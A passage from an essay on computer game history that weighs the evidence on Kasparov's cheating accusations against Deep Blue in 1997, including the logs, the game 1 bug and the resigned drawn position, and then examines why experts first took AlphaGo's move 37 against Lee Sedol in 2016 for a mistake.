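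Benjamin wrote that the logs show every move as Deep Blue's principal variation just before the machine played it. If the logs are genuine, this answers the charge that someone typed in a grandmaster's move, because the machine had chosen the same move itself.

The logs don't show why Deep Blue rejected Qb6, and Hsu told Price that he did not know. They were "somewhat basic" and could not record what all the chess chips were doing. The only way to find out would have been to use the terminal while the machine was thinking, which he said the rules forbade. The forum member sje, in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, was certain that nobody had cheated, but still thought IBM should have programmed "decently designed log files".

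This matters for Kasparov's request to see the line that made the pawns too dangerous to take. IBM may not have had a complete line to show him for move 36. For move 37, Qb6 has a low score in the log, so Deep Blue's decision not to play it needs little further explanation.

### Could IBM have altered them?

A reader with the username Deep_Port objected to Benjamin, in a comment under Silver's article, that IBM could have added the right moves before printing the logs if it thought its share price or image was worth it. Kasparov had raised the same difficulty on the evening of his defeat, when he told reporters, "There's probably no way to prove that Deep Blue is making this move."

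The sealed copy was supposed to deal with this, but it came late. Game 2 took place on 4 May and IBM agreed to the sealing on 10 May, so for six days IBM had sole control of the Game 2 record, which mattered most. Someone could still have compared the sealed copy with the files IBM later published, but there seems to be no report that anyone did.

The contents of the logs count somewhat against forgery. A forger who wanted to protect IBM would presumably have given 36.axb5 a comfortable lead over several depths. Instead, the machine drops Qb6 at the last minute, which its own designer could not explain, and the entry was awkward enough for Ban to draw the worst conclusion from it. The log's low score for 37.Qb6 is also consistent with the +0.64 given by Stockfish 14.1, a far stronger engine from 2021. None of this is proof, since a forger could have used Deep Blue itself to generate realistic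 numbers. But he would have needed to do it within days, mid-match, and the other people working on the machine would have had to miss it or keep quiet.

### Who was in the room

At least one person from outside the development team watched it at work. Christopher Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, wrote about the match at the time and returned to it five years later in a review of Hsu's memoir. In the review, *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002), he says that he was in the Deep Blue control room during the entire match and that "there was no human intervention". However, he says this in a single bracketed sentence and doesn't explain what he could see from where he sat.

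Ken Thompson, who observed the IBM team, knew as much about chess machines as almost anyone alive, so he would have been hard to fool. In his interview with Doggers, Kasparov accepts that Thompson was a "watchful eye", but he objects to the restarts and the extra terminals, which he says were across the street and probably at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, outside the city. Chabris and Thompson could not watch every terminal at once.

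The silence of those involved is also evidence against interference, since several grandmasters and engineers would have known about it or been well placed to suspect it. Frits Fritschy, a reader of Silver's article, argued that IBM would have been foolish to take the risk, because it already had its publicity and could have tried again the following year. He also argued that anyone involved could have earned money by exposing the fraud, and that chess players are independent and not very dependable when there is something to cover up.

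Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters whom Kasparov accused, supports him on the last point. According to Kasparov, Illescas's book reveals that IBM replaced the guard next to Kasparov's rest room with a Russian speaker, so that someone could understand what Kasparov and his assistant said to each other. If true, this reflects badly on IBM. But Kasparov uses Illescas's disclosures against IBM whenever he can, and he quotes nothing from him about a person choosing a move in game 2.

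### What other engines play

Anyone can run the two positions through another engine, and people have done so since the night of the game. The results depend a good deal on the engine. Several results appear in *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a long discussion on the forum TalkChess. The table adds those of Mader and Silver, with scores given in pawns from White's point of view.

| Engine | Choice at move 36 | Choice at move 37 |
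|---|---|---|
| Rebel 8.0 (1996) | – | Be4 |
| Fritz 5.32 | – | Did not find Be4 |
| Fritz 9 | Qb6; axb5 came fourth | – |
| Deep Shredder 9 | Qb6; axb5 came second | – |
| Komodo 8 | axb5, +0.84 | – |
| Stockfish 14.1 | – | Be4, +2.28 |

The usual objection to such tests is that they prove nothing about 1997. One reader of Silver's article compared them to asking what modern man would do 10,000 years after the caveman. The objection is fair for the newer engines, so the most valuable result is the one for Rebel 8.0, a commercial PC program released before the match. A forum member with the username dkl ran it for an hour in an emulator, and it chose 37.Be4. Deep Blue's supposedly superhuman move was therefore within reach of a program that Kasparov could have bought. dkl did not work out how long Rebel would have needed on a computer of the time, and it may have been many hours, but Deep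 Blue was vastly faster than any PC.

The same member suspected that working with ChessBase, which sells the chess program Fritz, had distorted Kasparov's view of how computers play, because Fritz was notorious for grabbing pawns.

Mader's results at move 36 seem to support Kasparov. He estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions in its seven minutes. He then ran two programs that were modern in 2006. Fritz 9 examined 74 billion positions in 21 hours and Deep Shredder 9 examined 65 billion in 47 hours, but both still chose 36.Qb6. Mader thought it odd that Deep Blue had done better with the same amount of work and, he assumed, a worse evaluation.

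His printouts are more informative than the engines' final choices because they show the scores falling during the search. Fritz at one point scored 36.Qb6 at +2.00 but ended at +1.04, and Deep Shredder's score fell from +1.39 to +0.52. In both engines' final lines, White's queen goes to b6 but retreats without taking the pawn on a6, and in Fritz's line White soon plays Be4. Given enough time, then, both engines dropped the capture of the second pawn from their main lines. Their analysis differed from Deep Blue's much more in the order of the moves than in the assessment of the danger.

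Silver's analysis with Komodo 8 suggests that the move order hardly mattered. Komodo scored 36.axb5 highest, at +0.84. But when Silver ran a deeper search on 36.Qb6 Rd8, the engine chose 37.Be4 there as well, with a score of +0.97 against Black's best defence. Even in Nunn's pawn-grabbing line, White could have kept a large advantage by playing 38.Qc6 instead of taking on a6. Deep Blue could therefore have played 36.Qb6 and kept its advantage, as long as it didn't then take every pawn on offer.

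The choice mattered more at move 37, where Stockfish 14.1 rates Be4 more than a pawn and a half better than Qb6. If a grandmaster had helped with only one of the two moves, this was the one worth helping with, but the chess program Rebel also found it.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, went through the 1997 games with the chess program Fritz on a laptop while preparing for his own match against a computer, then planned for 2001. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, he recalls that where a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. Where it depended on positional judgement, Fritz's choice was usually slightly better. Kramnik was shocked that Kasparov had lost to such an opponent. His recollection makes it hard to believe that a hidden grandmaster supplied the positional moves,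 though it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Kasparov's apology and what he still disputes

In 2015 Benjamin wrote that he was still waiting for an apology. Kasparov gave one two years later in his book *Deep Thinking*. In a passage that dkl quotes on TalkChess, Kasparov says that on what mattered most "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology." He writes that the moves that beat him in game 2 were unique only for their time, and that within five years commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves and improve on some of them. The engine on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds.

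In that passage he credits other engines with changing his mind and doesn't mention the logs or the witnesses. This makes sense, because he had first suspected human help because he believed no machine could play such moves, and now ordinary programs were playing them.

Kasparov kept some of his complaints. His interview with Doggers probably dates from October 2024, because the television series *Rematch* had just come out and Kasparov was playing in St. Louis that week. In it he says that IBM "failed to actually explain how it happened" when Deep Blue played 37.Be4. He grants that the move was not totally beyond the machine's depth. He also remembers that IBM showed him "some interesting drop in evaluation", which is roughly what one would expect if Qb6 had failed low. He still wants to see the line behind the drop.

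Kasparov can apologize and accept that Deep Blue found its own moves, yet still complain that IBM owed him a better account of how it found them. Given what Hsu said about the logs, he is probably right that he never got one, and perhaps nobody could have given him one. In the interview he says, "I say this, they say that," and leaves the matter there.

### The knight sacrifice in game 6

A separate suspicion concerns the last game, in which Kasparov played 7...h6 and Deep Blue replied with the sacrifice 8.Nxe6. The move was in the machine's opening book, so nobody needed to interfere during play. The dispute is about when it was added. Illescas has said that Benjamin told him to analyse this position on the morning of the game. Kasparov told Doggers that he had never played the line before, and asked why anyone would study it that day without "some kind of prescience". Together with the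 Russian-speaking guard, Illescas's account suggests that IBM might have overheard Kasparov's plans.

Hsu and Benjamin have both said that 8.Nxe6 had been in the book for weeks. Doggers noticed that this contradicted Illescas's earlier account and wrote to him. Illescas replied that he agreed with Benjamin, because Benjamin "knew better about the Caro–Kann", the opening played. He backed away from his first account without quite saying it was false. Kasparov was unmoved when Doggers told him, and said, "But it's there, you know."

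The logs can't show whether the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's book before the match, because the machine doesn't search when it plays from its book. A copy of the book dated before the match would settle the question. Without one, the best argument for IBM is that the sacrifice was already well known. Schaeffer and Plaat call 7...h6 a well-known opening blunder, so anyone preparing a machine for the Caro–Kann had good reason to include the reply. They supposed that Kasparov had mixed up the order of two moves, but he told Doggers that he had expected the white knight to retreat to e4.

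Kasparov seems to have got that expectation from another engine. Malcolm Pein, an international master, told Doggers that Kasparov's team was convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular program of the time. Pein was certain it did not, but he bought them a copy at their request. Kasparov no longer recalls the program's name, but he remembers seeing this position in it, with the knight going back to e4.

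## Which of Deep Blue's errors were mistaken for strength?

Kasparov and his team reportedly read too much into two of Deep Blue's worst moves. The first, 44...Rd1, came from a software bug and ended game 1 immediately. The second, 45.Ra6 in game 2, came from the limits of the machine's search and gave up a winning position, although Kasparov resigned in reply. Later accounts often confuse the two moves, which has produced a popular story that a bug won the match for Deep Blue.

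### A random move in a lost position

Kasparov played White in game 1. After 44.f6, with Deep Blue to move, he had a bishop and an extra pawn for a rook, and two of his pawns were close to becoming queens.

```
8  . . . . r . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . p . . P P k
5  . p . r . . . .
4  p P . . p . R .
3  P . B . . . . .
2  . . P . . K . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Deep Blue, playing Black, was lost, but 44...Rf5+ would have made the win harder for White. Friedel reprints Nunn's notes from 1997, in which Nunn recommends 45.Ke3 in reply and follows the line to move 58, where Black is still giving checks. If White instead plays 45.Kg3, Black threatens mate with a rook on h5 after 45...Rf3+ 46.Kh4 Rd8 47.f7 Rd5. Deep Blue played 44...Rd1, which gives no check and does nothing to stop White's pawns. Kasparov pushed 45.g7 and the Deep Blue team resigned.

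Hsu attributes the move to a bug in his memoir, *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), which a member of Hyatt's forum discussion quotes. He writes that the machine was going to play 44...Rf5 but instead played "the instantly losing move 44...Rd1" (p. 223). The team had seen the same bug in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen, when it made Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version of the machine, give up a pawn for nothing. The bug had to do with how the program handled its time, and Joseph Hoane, one of the developers, stayed late after game 1 and fixed it.

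Murray Campbell gave the same explanation to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), and repeated it in Foo's radio programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said that the machine had been working out how to hold out longest, but "at the last second, it switched to a completely different move". One would expect a fault in the handling of time to cause a last-second switch like this.

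Deep Blue's 44...Rd1 seems to have come from a fault that made the program play a move its search had not chosen. People often call the move random, which can suggest that someone had programmed Deep Blue to choose randomly when it was stuck, but nothing in Hsu's account supports that.

Black was already losing when Deep Blue played 44...Rd1, so the move was not an error by the definition of v\*, the value of a position under perfect play. The errors that mattered came earlier. In the TalkChess discussion of game 2, a member who also ran game 1 through Stockfish 14.1 lists 22...g4, 34...Qxf1 and 36...Kf8 as errors. That fits an early finding, reported by Schaeffer and Plaat, that Deep Blue could still have drawn after the queens came off.

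### Did Kasparov's team see deep calculation in it?

Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. According to Nate Silver, they concluded that the machine had searched far enough ahead to find that the more natural move also lost. In a 2014 documentary he described Deep Blue's 44th move as "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good".

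Some evidence supports the first half of the story. Nunn's notes to 44...Rd1 refer readers to "Frederic's piece" for an analysis of 44...Rf5+. This is presumably Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, so somebody on the team did study the alternative in 1997. Friedel was there, so it is strange that he neither confirmed nor denied the story when he wrote about the documentary. He printed Nunn's analysis and told readers to judge for themselves whether the remark was justified.

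If the team did reason this way, their reasoning was understandable but had a weak point. Nunn's line after 44...Rf5+ is 29 ply long, more than twice the depth to which Deep Blue normally searched every move, so an opponent who believed that the machine had searched to the end of it would have had good reason to be frightened. But an engine in a lost position normally chooses the move that holds out longest, so even a very deep search should have preferred 44...Rf5+.

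Hyatt, a chess programmer, made a similar mistake in 2012. When the bug story came up on the forum, he called it nonsense and suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw. He accepted that the bug was real after someone quoted Hsu's book. He had proofread the manuscript more than ten years earlier but had forgotten the passage. Another member later remarked that Hyatt's first explanation had implied an incredibly deep search. Hyatt's mistake makes it easier to believe that Kasparov's advisers, who could not have known about the bug, were wrong too.

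The second half of the story, that the move affected how Kasparov played afterwards, is much weaker. Mig Greengard, his aide and publicist for 14 years, asked him about it for Foo's programme and reported that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. Kasparov might deny it even if it were true, since few people like to admit that a bug scared them.

Better evidence comes from Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* (2017), which Leto quotes at length in the TalkChess discussion *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Kasparov recalls wondering, as he was losing game 2, how "the time-wasting computer from game one" had managed such a masterpiece. He isn't arguing about the bug there, so he had no reason to slant the remark, and it suggests that game 1 had not left him in awe of the machine. This fits Schaeffer and Plaat's description of him as exuberant after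 game 1, while the Deep Blue team looked on sullenly.

### How the bug moved to game 2

Nate Silver's book made the bug widely known in September 2012, and the press soon linked it to the wrong move. In *Wired*, Finley (2012) wrote that Kasparov and other masters blamed the defeat on a single move, a sacrifice made either at the end of the first game or at the beginning of the second, "depending on who's telling the story". He quoted Yasser Seirawan, who had called the move "incredibly refined" because it defended while ahead and cut out any hint of a counterattack. He then reported that one of the machine's designers attributed the move to a bug.

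Seirawan's description cannot apply to 44...Rd1, because Deep Blue was losing, not defending a lead, and the move prevented nothing. Silver, writing for ChessBase, connects the same quotation with the pawns Deep Blue did not take in game 2. Finley combined a comment on one of the machine's most admired moves with an explanation of one of its worst.

His article also says Campbell told Nate Silver that Kasparov took the counterintuitive play for "a sign of superior intelligence," but that sentence is apparently Silver's own. Campbell was more careful, telling Foo that he had a theory about Kasparov's state of mind but didn't know if it was true.

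The mix-up has lasted. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (The Conversation, 2017) mentions speculation that Deep Blue won only because of the bug in the first game. In an interview, Doggers told Kasparov that Hsu's book had attributed the missed draw in game 2 to a bug. Kasparov replied that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor". Hsu discusses 45.Ra6 in his book under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins", but he says there that Hoane had already fixed the bug from game 1.

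### The resignation

In game 2 Deep Blue played White and had outplayed Kasparov since 36.axb5 and 37.Be4. On move 43 Kasparov checked with his queen, "almost out of spite", he writes in *Deep Thinking*. He barely noticed that the white king moved towards the centre, to f1, instead of into the corner. Deep Blue then attacked his queen with 45.Ra6, and he resigned. This was the final position, with Black to move.

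```
8  . r . . . . . .
7  . . . . . k p .
6  R q Q b . p . p
5  . p . P p P . .
4  . P p . B . . .
3  . . P . . . . P
2  . . . . . . P .
1  . . . . . K . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Kasparov could have drawn with 45...Qe3, according to one of The Independent's chess columns. The black queen abandons the bishop on d6 and heads for the white king, which has little shelter. The obvious reply is to exchange queens, but the column rightly calls Black "hopelessly placed" after 45...Qxc6 46.dxc6 Rc8 47.Ra7+ Rc7 48.Ra5. Black's rook is stuck in front of White's c-pawn, and the pawn on b5 will fall.

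After 46.Qxd6 White is a bishop ahead. Black plays the quiet move 46...Re8, bringing the rook over to protect the king. A second column in The Independent, by William Hartston, gives the simplest finish: 47.Bf3 Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+, with a draw by perpetual check.

White can try to give the king more room with 47.h4. Taking the bishop with 47...Qxe4 then loses to 48.Ra7+ Kf8 49.Qd7. The saving move is another quiet one, 47...h5. Nunn continues 48.Bf3 Qc1+ 49.Kf2 Qd2+ 50.Be2 Qf4+ and calls the position level. If Black plays 47...Re7 instead, the white king escapes the checks through g4, which a black pawn on h5 would have guarded.

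This line explains why Deep Blue missed the draw. Nunn's line runs 12 ply, counting from 45.Ra6, and an engine has to search further to find that the checks keep repeating. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 ply in a three-minute search. It could search checks more deeply, but 46...Re8 and 47...h5 are not checks. Until its search reached the repetition, it would have counted White as a bishop up and scored the position very highly.

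According to Hartston, C.J. Tan came on stage during game 3 to announce that the developers had given Deep Blue the position after 45...Qe3, and that it had evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes. The search for 45.Ra6 had started two ply earlier. If Tan's report is right, Deep Blue only narrowly missed the draw, as Schaeffer and Plaat also concluded.

### How Kasparov found out

People following the game online began analysing the final position almost at once. Hyatt recalled on TalkChess that he and several others spent all night "using every computer we had" to convince everybody that it was drawn. He thought his program, Crafty, had found the draw after an extremely long search. By morning the analysts had concluded that the position was drawn, and Kasparov's team checked this before telling him.

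Accounts differ on how Kasparov learned of the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat say that his team waited to tell him until he had had a glass of wine at lunch, and that he thought for five minutes before he accepted it. Kasparov remembers hearing it on Fifth Avenue, as he walked to lunch, from his assistant, Yuri Dokhoian, who looked grim. "Perpetual check. Queen to e3. Draw," Dokhoian told him in Russian. Kasparov stopped with his hands on his head, then went over the variations in his mind throughout lunch. He writes that it was as if he had lost the game twice.

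Kasparov told Doggers why he had not tried the move: "In a human game, I would have played 45...Qe3 ..." This might be hindsight, since he said it more than 25 years later, but he had given much the same reason in *Time* within weeks of the match.

His book shows that he had considered the move without working it out, discarding the queen's raid as "desperate and pointless". He had reasoned that computers are especially good at long series of checks, so a machine that had played so well would not have let its king be chased into a draw. This was a fair rule about engines, but the drawing line depended on two moves that were not checks.

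### Is the final position really a draw?

Most of the evidence indicates that the position in which Kasparov resigned game 2 was a draw, though nobody has proved it. Engines can usually look up the exact result only when seven or fewer pieces are left, and this position had 20.

The newspaper columns did not mention White's most dangerous try, 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6, when 48...Qxe4 49.d6 attacks both the black queen and rook. A 2007 forum post cited analysis by Rybka, a leading engine of that period, in which Black runs out of checks after 49...Qd3+ 50.Kg1 Re8 51.Ra1 and White's attack continues. Ten years later, in another part of *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL tried the line with Stockfish 8, which chose 49...Qb1+, winning a pawn with check on the next move, and scored the position as exactly equal. Another member concluded that Black can also hold in Rybka's line with 51...h5.

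In a newer test, *Hi... I'm working on engine research* (FireDragon761138, 2025) annotates the whole game using Stockfish's search with a different neural network. The engine examined 10 million positions per move, a number Deep Blue would have reached in less than a tenth of a second.

| Engine | Year | Verdict after 45...Qe3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | Draw, after several minutes |
| Crafty, as Hyatt recalls | 1997 | 0.00, after a very long search |
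| Rybka | 2007 | White's attack continues |
| Stockfish 8 | 2017 | 0.00 |
| Stockfish search with another network | 2025 | +0.84 for White |

The last score contradicts the others less than it seems to, because the engine's principal variation leads to a rook ending with White a pawn up, and such endings are often drawn. The same engine's score for exchanging queens with 45.Qxb6 is more informative. It is +2.69 for White, so the mistake, 45.Ra6, reduced White's advantage by nearly two pawns. Kasparov also told Doggers that the exchange would have won easily.

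Nunn had put his question mark on the previous move, 44.Kf1, because Black would have had no perpetual check with White's king in the corner. The 2025 engine rates 44.Kf1 only slightly below its first choice, 44.Kh2, since White could still exchange queens a move later.

A few people still doubt that the position was a draw. Uri Blass, a regular on TalkChess, thought that the programs showing a draw were wrong because they treated equal material as an equal position when White still had some advantage. He offered to play the white side by correspondence, though he admitted he wasn't sure he would win. In the 2017 discussion, Lyudmil Tsvetkov insisted that White wins in every line, but others kept finding defences. Blass may be right that Black would have had to defend a difficult position for a long time, but that was still much better than resigning.

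### The benefit of the doubt

Greengard explained to Foo what went wrong in game 2. He said that a player in trouble against a human thinks their opponent may have miscalculated and takes the chance, but against a machine, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

Whether 45...Qe3 draws doesn't depend on who is playing White. An opponent's strength can be a reason to expect a trick to fail, but is a poor reason to resign without looking, because Kasparov would have lost only time and effort if the trick had failed. Those did matter to him, and he writes that it hurt to keep looking at the position and that he wanted to keep some dignity and save energy for the next game. His trust in the machine probably convinced him that he was lost, and he was too exhausted to check.

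If Campbell's story is right, Kasparov's team did check the position after game 1, for much of a night. But they assumed the move had a reason and were looking for it. Analysis alone was unlikely to correct them, because 44...Rf5+ does lose, and any winning line they found for White would have looked like one the machine had already calculated. The log might have helped, since by Hsu's account the machine had selected a different move from the one it played, but the team didn't have it.

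Even people who knew about the missed draw found it hard to stop trusting Deep Blue. Hartston called Tan's announcement "the definitive pronouncement" on 45...Qe3, although it relied on analysis by Deep Blue, which had blundered into the draw two days before.

### Did a bug decide the match?

There is good evidence for the bug. Hsu described it ten years before the story became popular, Campbell agrees with him, and the same fault had already spoiled a training game. Both men worked for IBM, but neither had much to gain from inventing an embarrassing mistake. Kasparov's team probably puzzled over the move, and may have taken it for deep calculation.

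The claim that the bug made Kasparov resign game 2 is little more than a guess. He denies it, and the course of game 2 adequately explains his resignation. He had spent nearly four hours in a passive position he hated, against a machine that had not taken the pawns he expected it to take. That was enough to make him overrate its next few moves. If Hoane's repair worked, the bug did not produce 45.Ra6 either.

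Kasparov's resignation in game 2 is more likely to have decided the match than the end of game 1. With a draw in game 2 and the same results elsewhere, the score would have been 3–3, though the other games might have gone differently too. Kasparov writes that the shame of resigning a drawn position made it nearly impossible for him to play, but he is not sure that the match would have turned out otherwise. He also told Doggers that game 5 left him drained and confused, and that he needed a rest day after it. The Independent's columnist likewise thought game 5 "really stifled Kasparov's spirit", while Schaeffer and Plaat thought he already looked beaten after game 4. None of them traces his collapse to the end of game 1.

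## Why did professionals first take move 37 for a mistake?

In Seoul on 10 March 2016, experts at first trusted AlphaGo too little, whereas Kasparov had resigned a drawn game in 1997 because he trusted Deep Blue too much. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before and was playing Black in the second. Towards the end of the first hour, it played move 37 in a fairly open area on the right-hand side of the board. Some of the people best qualified to judge the move thought somebody must have put the stone in the wrong place.

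### The point on the board

AlphaGo played move 37 at P10. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who watched the game live, gives this point in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post published the next day, and a player in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* praised "the p10 shoulder hit". Some later accounts misplace the stone. The web page *Move 37* puts it at K10, the exact centre of the board, six lines from the white stone it was meant to press.

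Lee had just played that white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory on that side. P10 touches it diagonally from the fifth line. The diagram shows part of the right-hand side with only these two stones and three other points.

```
12  . . . . . . .
11  . . 1 W . . .
10  . . B 2 . . .
 9  . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . .
 7  . . 3 . . . .
    N O P Q R S T
```

B is AlphaGo's stone and W is Lee's. Lee replied at point 1 (P11). Point 2 (Q10) is the reply Regan thought of first. Point 3 (P7) is where Michael Redmond, a commentator on the English broadcast, thought Black would more normally have played.

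### A slip of the hand?

Redmond, who held the highest professional rank, ninth dan, was commentating with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he didn't believe it belonged there. One of the two called it "a very surprising move" and the other said, "I thought it was a mistake." Accounts usually attribute the second remark to Redmond, though it may have been Garlock's. Either way, Redmond seems to have had the same thought, since Regan reports that he suspected a transmission error.

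It was sensible to suspect that someone had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo could not move stones, so Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer, sat opposite Lee and placed them for it, and the commentators then had to copy the position. According to an Inverse article about a documentary on the match, the announcers thought Huang had made the error. An amateur in emeraldemon's thread had also imagined Huang realising in the middle of a game that he had misplaced a stone.

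Go players also knew how older programs failed. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, says in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that a lot of software makes many sensible moves and then "suddenly loses the plot". AlphaGo had not done this against Fan. Manning could not tell which player was the computer, and Fan said he might have taken AlphaGo for a real person, a little strange but very strong. Redmond had found AlphaGo's openings in that match too orthodox, and he saw nothing original in its first game against Lee. People who had studied AlphaGo therefore expected it to play like a human, so a move no human would play looked to them like an error.

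In both matches, experts who saw an unexpected move suspected human interference. Kasparov thought that a grandmaster had improved the machine's play, whereas the commentators in Seoul thought that an assistant had misplaced the stone. The commentators' suspicion was much easier to test, because their screens could confirm where the stone was, though not whether the move was good. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes one of them double-checking his screens and saying, "I think we're seeing an original move."

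Reports from other countries are less precise. A member of emeraldemon's thread had read that Gu Li, one of China's best players, and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move and called it worthy of a fourth- or fifth-dan professional. He asked whether this was the shoulder hit, and nobody in the thread confirmed it. *AlphaGo beats South Korean Lee Sedol in 2nd match*, a report on the Shanghai news site Shine, says commentators described two of AlphaGo's moves as fatal mistakes and algorithm errors, but it doesn't say which moves.

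Move 13 may have shocked the professionals before move 37 did. In the forum thread *O Meien on AlphaGo* (2019), John Fairbairn summarises the recollections of O Meien, a professional in Japan. The professionals had been happy with AlphaGo's first few moves as Black, until move 13 "wiped the smiles off their faces". Shine also singles out move 13, which one commentator said he had never seen in human play.

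### Lee's fifteen minutes

Lee's own reaction is hard to reconstruct, even though the game was filmed. In the best-known version, he saw the move, stood up and left the room. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* gives this version and adds that he came back composed and played his reply. But according to a viewer's comment under the documentary *AlphaGo*, Lee was already away on a break and discovered the stone when he came back. An anonymous comment is a weak source, but the viewer had just watched the scene, so this account is probably right. If it is, Lee didn't leave the room because of the move, however he felt when he saw it.

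The sources agree on a figure of about 15 minutes but not on what it measures. Regan writes that Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. Blay writes in *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from two days after the game, that Lee was out of the room for 15 minutes. Others say he thought for nearly 15 minutes after coming back. These accounts probably describe the same 15 minutes. Regan's is the most useful because it refers to the clock, which ran whether or not Lee was at the board.

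By that count Lee spent about a sixth of his remaining time on one reply. This shows that he found the move hard to answer, but not that he thought it was good, since a player may also think at length about how to punish an apparent blunder. The lost time may have hurt him later. In the last quarter of the game he had only a minute for each move, and Regan thought Lee stumbled for lack of time.

### What the fifth line gives away

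Shoulder hits are common in Go, but the height of this one surprised the professionals. Players normally use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line. The defender extends along the third line and takes the territory below it, while the attacker gets a row of stones on the fourth line, facing the centre. Players regard this as a fair exchange.

One more line makes a large difference to territory. If White's stones ran right round the board on the third line, with Black's just inside them on the fourth, White would have 192 points and Black 169 under Chinese rules, which count both stones and territory. If both rings were one line closer to the centre, White would have 240 points and Black 121, so White's lead would grow from 23 points to 119. No real game looks like this, but the example explains the traditional advice against pressing an opponent along the fourth line, which gives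 the opponent more territory than influence in the centre can make up for.

By this standard, P10 favored White. Regan first thought it looked like a beginner's move that would let White firm up the whole right side with Q10. Redmond's P7 was the conventional choice. It would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared a slide to R8, underneath the area White was claiming. AlphaGo seemed to be neglecting those stones and helping White gain territory.

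Fan Hui later said that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would ever have played it. The second claim is probably too strong. Robert Jasiek pointed out in emeraldemon's thread that the professional Takemiya, when building a huge centre, had played even higher, on the sixth line, and let his opponents have territory on the fourth. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move. A few professionals had evidently made this kind of trade before, though perhaps never in a position like this one.

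### What the stone gained

Lee did not take the right side at once. Black's stone also had influence towards the centre and the top of the board, and Regan says that Lee felt he had to defend in that direction with P11. Late in the game Black forced him back to the points from S10 to S7, on the second line. Lee never completed the large fourth-line territory that had made P10 look so bad. But more than a hundred moves had been played by then, so the shoulder hit can't have been the only cause.

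The best explanation from that day is based on stones that AlphaGo, playing Black, had already placed. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, begins with move 13. Professionals would first have extended along the bottom of the board, but AlphaGo built a position at the top. Its 15th move was a peep, a move that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart. Players usually save this peep for much later, and never play it without first making the extension at the bottom. AlphaGo added another stone there at move 29. In Kierulf's view, the shoulder hit at move 37 then made "the whole thing work", and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory in that area.

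Anyone who compared moves 13, 15 and 37 with the usual patterns, one at a time, could have counted three errors. The case for move 37 depends on how it worked with distant stones, which is hard to see from the exchange between P10 and Q11 alone. It also depends on Black being flexible, because influence is worth more to a player who doesn't mind where it becomes territory. Kierulf describes how Lee later threatened the territory at the top and AlphaGo took points in the centre instead.

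### From odd to beautiful

Fan Hui gave the most detailed account of changing his mind. He thought the move was odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. "I've never seen a human play this move," he said. "So beautiful." He was better prepared than the other professionals because he had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and advising DeepMind. He may well have understood the move as quickly as he said, but he was on DeepMind's side and told the story after AlphaGo had won.

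Opinions during the game were more cautious. Once Redmond and Garlock knew the stone was in the right place, they stopped calling the move a slip and called it original, which was not necessarily praise. Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo?* quotes a remark that was probably about this move: "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move." The game lasted 211 moves, so move 37 was too early to expect a firmer judgment.

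The commentators were still unsure much later. Around move 150, Myungwan Kim, another ninth-dan professional, reportedly said on the American Go Association's broadcast that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps by not starting a fight at the top. According to Shine, one commentator thought that AlphaGo's odd early moves had put Lee slightly ahead. Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning from the halfway point, while American Go E-Journal reports that the professionals still couldn't tell who was ahead.

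The praise came after the result was known. The Los Angeles Times' *The King of Go meets his match in a computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis telling the press conference that AlphaGo had played "some really surprising and beautiful moves". In the American Go E-Journal's version, he adds "according to the commentators". Redmond saw great beauty in the whole opening. In an interview with the American Go E-Journal the following day, he called the game exquisite and said the shoulder hit had really surprised him.

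Shine says that the apparent mistakes "began to be regarded as intentional moves" when the game turned against Lee, and that the result proved them right. But the result can't prove that, because a player can win despite a bad move. Several of the people who praised AlphaGo that week did not think move 37 had decided the game. Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. According to DeepMind's match page, Yoo Changhyuk, a ninth-dan commentator in Korea, blamed mistakes that Lee made in the final countdown periods. Regan cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. Lee disagreed with all of them and said that he had never felt he was leading.

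Blay suggested that AlphaGo might have played one of several merely adequate moves because it was already sure of winning. That explanation fits move 37 badly, because Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident from the halfway point, and move 37 came little more than a sixth of the way through the game.

Hassabis's later description of the move as critical therefore goes well beyond what the experts said at the time. They had good reasons to find the move interesting and a few reasons to think it was good, but they could learn very little from the final result about how good it was.

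### One in ten thousand

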